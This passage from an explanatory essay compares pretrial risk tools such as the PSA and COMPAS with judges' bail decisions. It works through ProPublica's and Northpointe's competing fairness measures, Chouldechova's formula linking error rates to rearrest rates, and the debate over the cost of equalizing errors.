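Violent arrests show why that can be enough. About 5% of the defendants in the trial had one. If the rate among the 195 was twice as high, and preventing a violent arrest is the only good reason for bail, the PSA system would have been right about roughly 20 of them and wrong about roughly 175. Even if it was right about all 89 of the others, it would have made about 175 mistakes, while the judge would have made about 109 (20 plus 89). For new arrests of any kind, which about a quarter of defendants had, the same calculation is too close to show which made fewer mistakes.

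The result also depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. For violent arrests, the judges did better when an unnecessary cash bail was counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, it was unclear from the data whether the judges or the PSA system did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA system was clearly preferable.

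This finding applies to Dane County's system, but it is weaker evidence against the scores. If only 5% of people commit the offence in question, a court that gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong about 5% of the time, so any stricter system will tend to look worse. The PSA system was stricter because of the county's decision framework, which officials could relax without changing the scores.

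The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model, the facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judges and chose unnecessary cash bail more often. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what newer models would do.

### Tool, outcome and method

The studies differ in what they compared as well as in what they found.

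| Study | What competed with people | Outcome | Basis of comparison | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | COMPAS and LSI-R | New arrest or return to custody | Lay people predicting the same cases | About equal in one dataset, tools in three |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Machine learning model | Mainly missed court dates | Equal jailing or equal crime | Model |
| Angelova and colleagues | A city's own points tool | Missed court or new arrest | Equal release rates | Tool, against 90% of judges |
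| Ben-Michael and colleagues | PSA and local framework | Missed court, new arrest and violent arrest, separately | The framework's own cut-offs | Judges |

How each study compared the algorithm with judges probably matters most. Kleinberg and Angelova let the algorithm choose whom to release but held the jailing or release rate fixed, so they mainly tested how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the cut-offs chosen by Dane County's officials, so they tested the ranking and the strictness of the cut-offs together.

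The tool's complexity probably matters less. The points tool that Angelova and colleagues studied predicted misconduct about as well as a machine learning model like Kleinberg's. But a simple tool can predict poorly in a particular place, as the PSA may have in Dane County.

The judges in Dane County and Angelova's city also differ. Commissioner Hanson, who made most of the Dane County decisions, may have been as skilled as the best tenth of judges in Angelova's city. He also heard from lawyers on both sides.

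A judge can therefore reasonably trust a tested score to rank defendants by risk and still reject the recommendation attached to it. Most of the judges in these studies would have done better to rely more on the ranking, but that doesn't mean they should adopt a cut-off that a local committee chose before anyone had checked how the scores performed there.

### ProPublica's charge and Northpointe's reply

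Average accuracy can hide differences between groups. Larson and colleagues treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction that a Broward defendant would be arrested again within two years, and counted the wrong predictions. The percentages below come from their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| Measure | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (p): share of all defendants with a new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
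| False positive rate (FPR): share rated medium or high among those with no new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR): share rated low among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share with a new arrest among those rated medium or high | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

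Northpointe replied that the last row was the proper test, because a judge who reads a score doesn't know how the defendant will behave and needs to know what the score implies. On that test, a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, though Black defendants with such a score were arrested slightly more often than white defendants. Northpointe calls this kind of equality predictive parity. Anthony Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race.

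Northpointe looked at the question from the position of a judge who has a score and wants to know the risk, while ProPublica looked at it from the position of a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance that the tool will label him dangerous anyway.

The racial gap remains if only high scores are counted as predictions of reoffending, as some critics said ProPublica should have done. With this stricter definition, Larson and colleagues found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high rating.

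By Northpointe's own test, a high COMPAS score exaggerated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women had a new arrest within two years. Northpointe sold a separate assessment for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both claims are true

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by arithmetic:

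FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first part of the formula, p/(1 − p), is the number of people who reoffend for each person who does not. The last part, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool correctly rates as higher risk. Multiplying these gives the number of correct higher-risk ratings for each person who does not reoffend. The middle part, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of false higher-risk ratings for each correct one. The product of all three is therefore the number of false higher-risk ratings for each person who does not reoffend, which is the false positive rate.

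The Broward figures fit:

| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The two groups differ most in their false positive rates. If COMPAS had performed identically for both groups on the other two measures, at the levels Larson and colleagues found for all defendants together (a positive predictive value of 61.4% and a false negative rate of 37.4%), the false positive rate would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. About three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in the groups' rearrest rates.

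Equal error rates would have created a different inequality. If both groups had a false positive rate of 32.4% and a false negative rate of 37.4%, a medium or high score would have meant a 67% chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 56% for a white one. White defendants could then complain that courts treated them as dangerous on weaker evidence. No choice of cut-off can equalize both the error rates and the chance of a new arrest among those scored medium or high, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

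The same arithmetic would apply to judges. If the groups' rearrest rates differed, a judge who set bail without a score, and whose decisions proved equally justified for both groups, would still have different error rates for the two groups.

ProPublica's rearrest figures are too high. The reporters had to drop people they could not follow for two years, but they kept any of them who had already been arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* shows that this raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in errors remains. If those rates stay the same, the share of people rated medium or high risk who were arrested again falls from 61% to about 52%, and the scores look less reliable than either ProPublica or Northpointe reported.

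The gap can be harmful even though it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a policy in which a high rating adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Suppose each defendant in Broward County with a medium or high score received six extra months. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.7 extra months and white defendants 1.4. Judges don't apply scores this mechanically, but their sentences come closer to this result the more they follow the scores.

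### The cost of closing the gap

A court that wanted equal false positive rates could require a higher score before treating a Black defendant as high risk. Chouldechova's formula gives a rough estimate that lowering the Black false positive rate from 44.8% to 23.5%, with the PPV unchanged, would remove the high-risk label from about 380 people who were not rearrested and about 650 who were. The number of rearrested people who lost the label would probably be lower in practice, because people with higher scores are more likely to reoffend, so a higher cut-off would raise the PPV. Using a separate cut-off for each race would invite a constitutional challenge.

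Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that meeting the common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that this estimate of the loss treats rearrest as a true measure of crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, narrowing the gap between the groups would make the tool worse at predicting arrests but could make it better at predicting crime.

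The argument is sound where policing is very uneven. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods with equal crime and unequal arrests, giving everyone the same score would match arrest records less well and actual crime better. But it is hard to know how closely Broward County resembles that example. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. That is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of what is lost by making scores fairer, but it also makes it hard for them to show that nothing is lost.

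Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that models such as COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in the data, but their evidence for this is weaker. They describe ProPublica's Broward records as COMPAS's training data, but reporters assembled those records long after Northpointe had built the tool. A new model fitted to the records can show how bias might grow, but not how Northpointe's formula came to treat people as it does. They also conclude that race causes higher COMPAS scores, whereas Rudin and her colleagues found that race added almost nothing once they had properly accounted for age.

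A tool may not involve this trade-off when it is compared with unaided judges. The algorithm in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation could reduce racial disparities while also reducing either crime or jailing, because the judges' decisions left so much room to improve on both.
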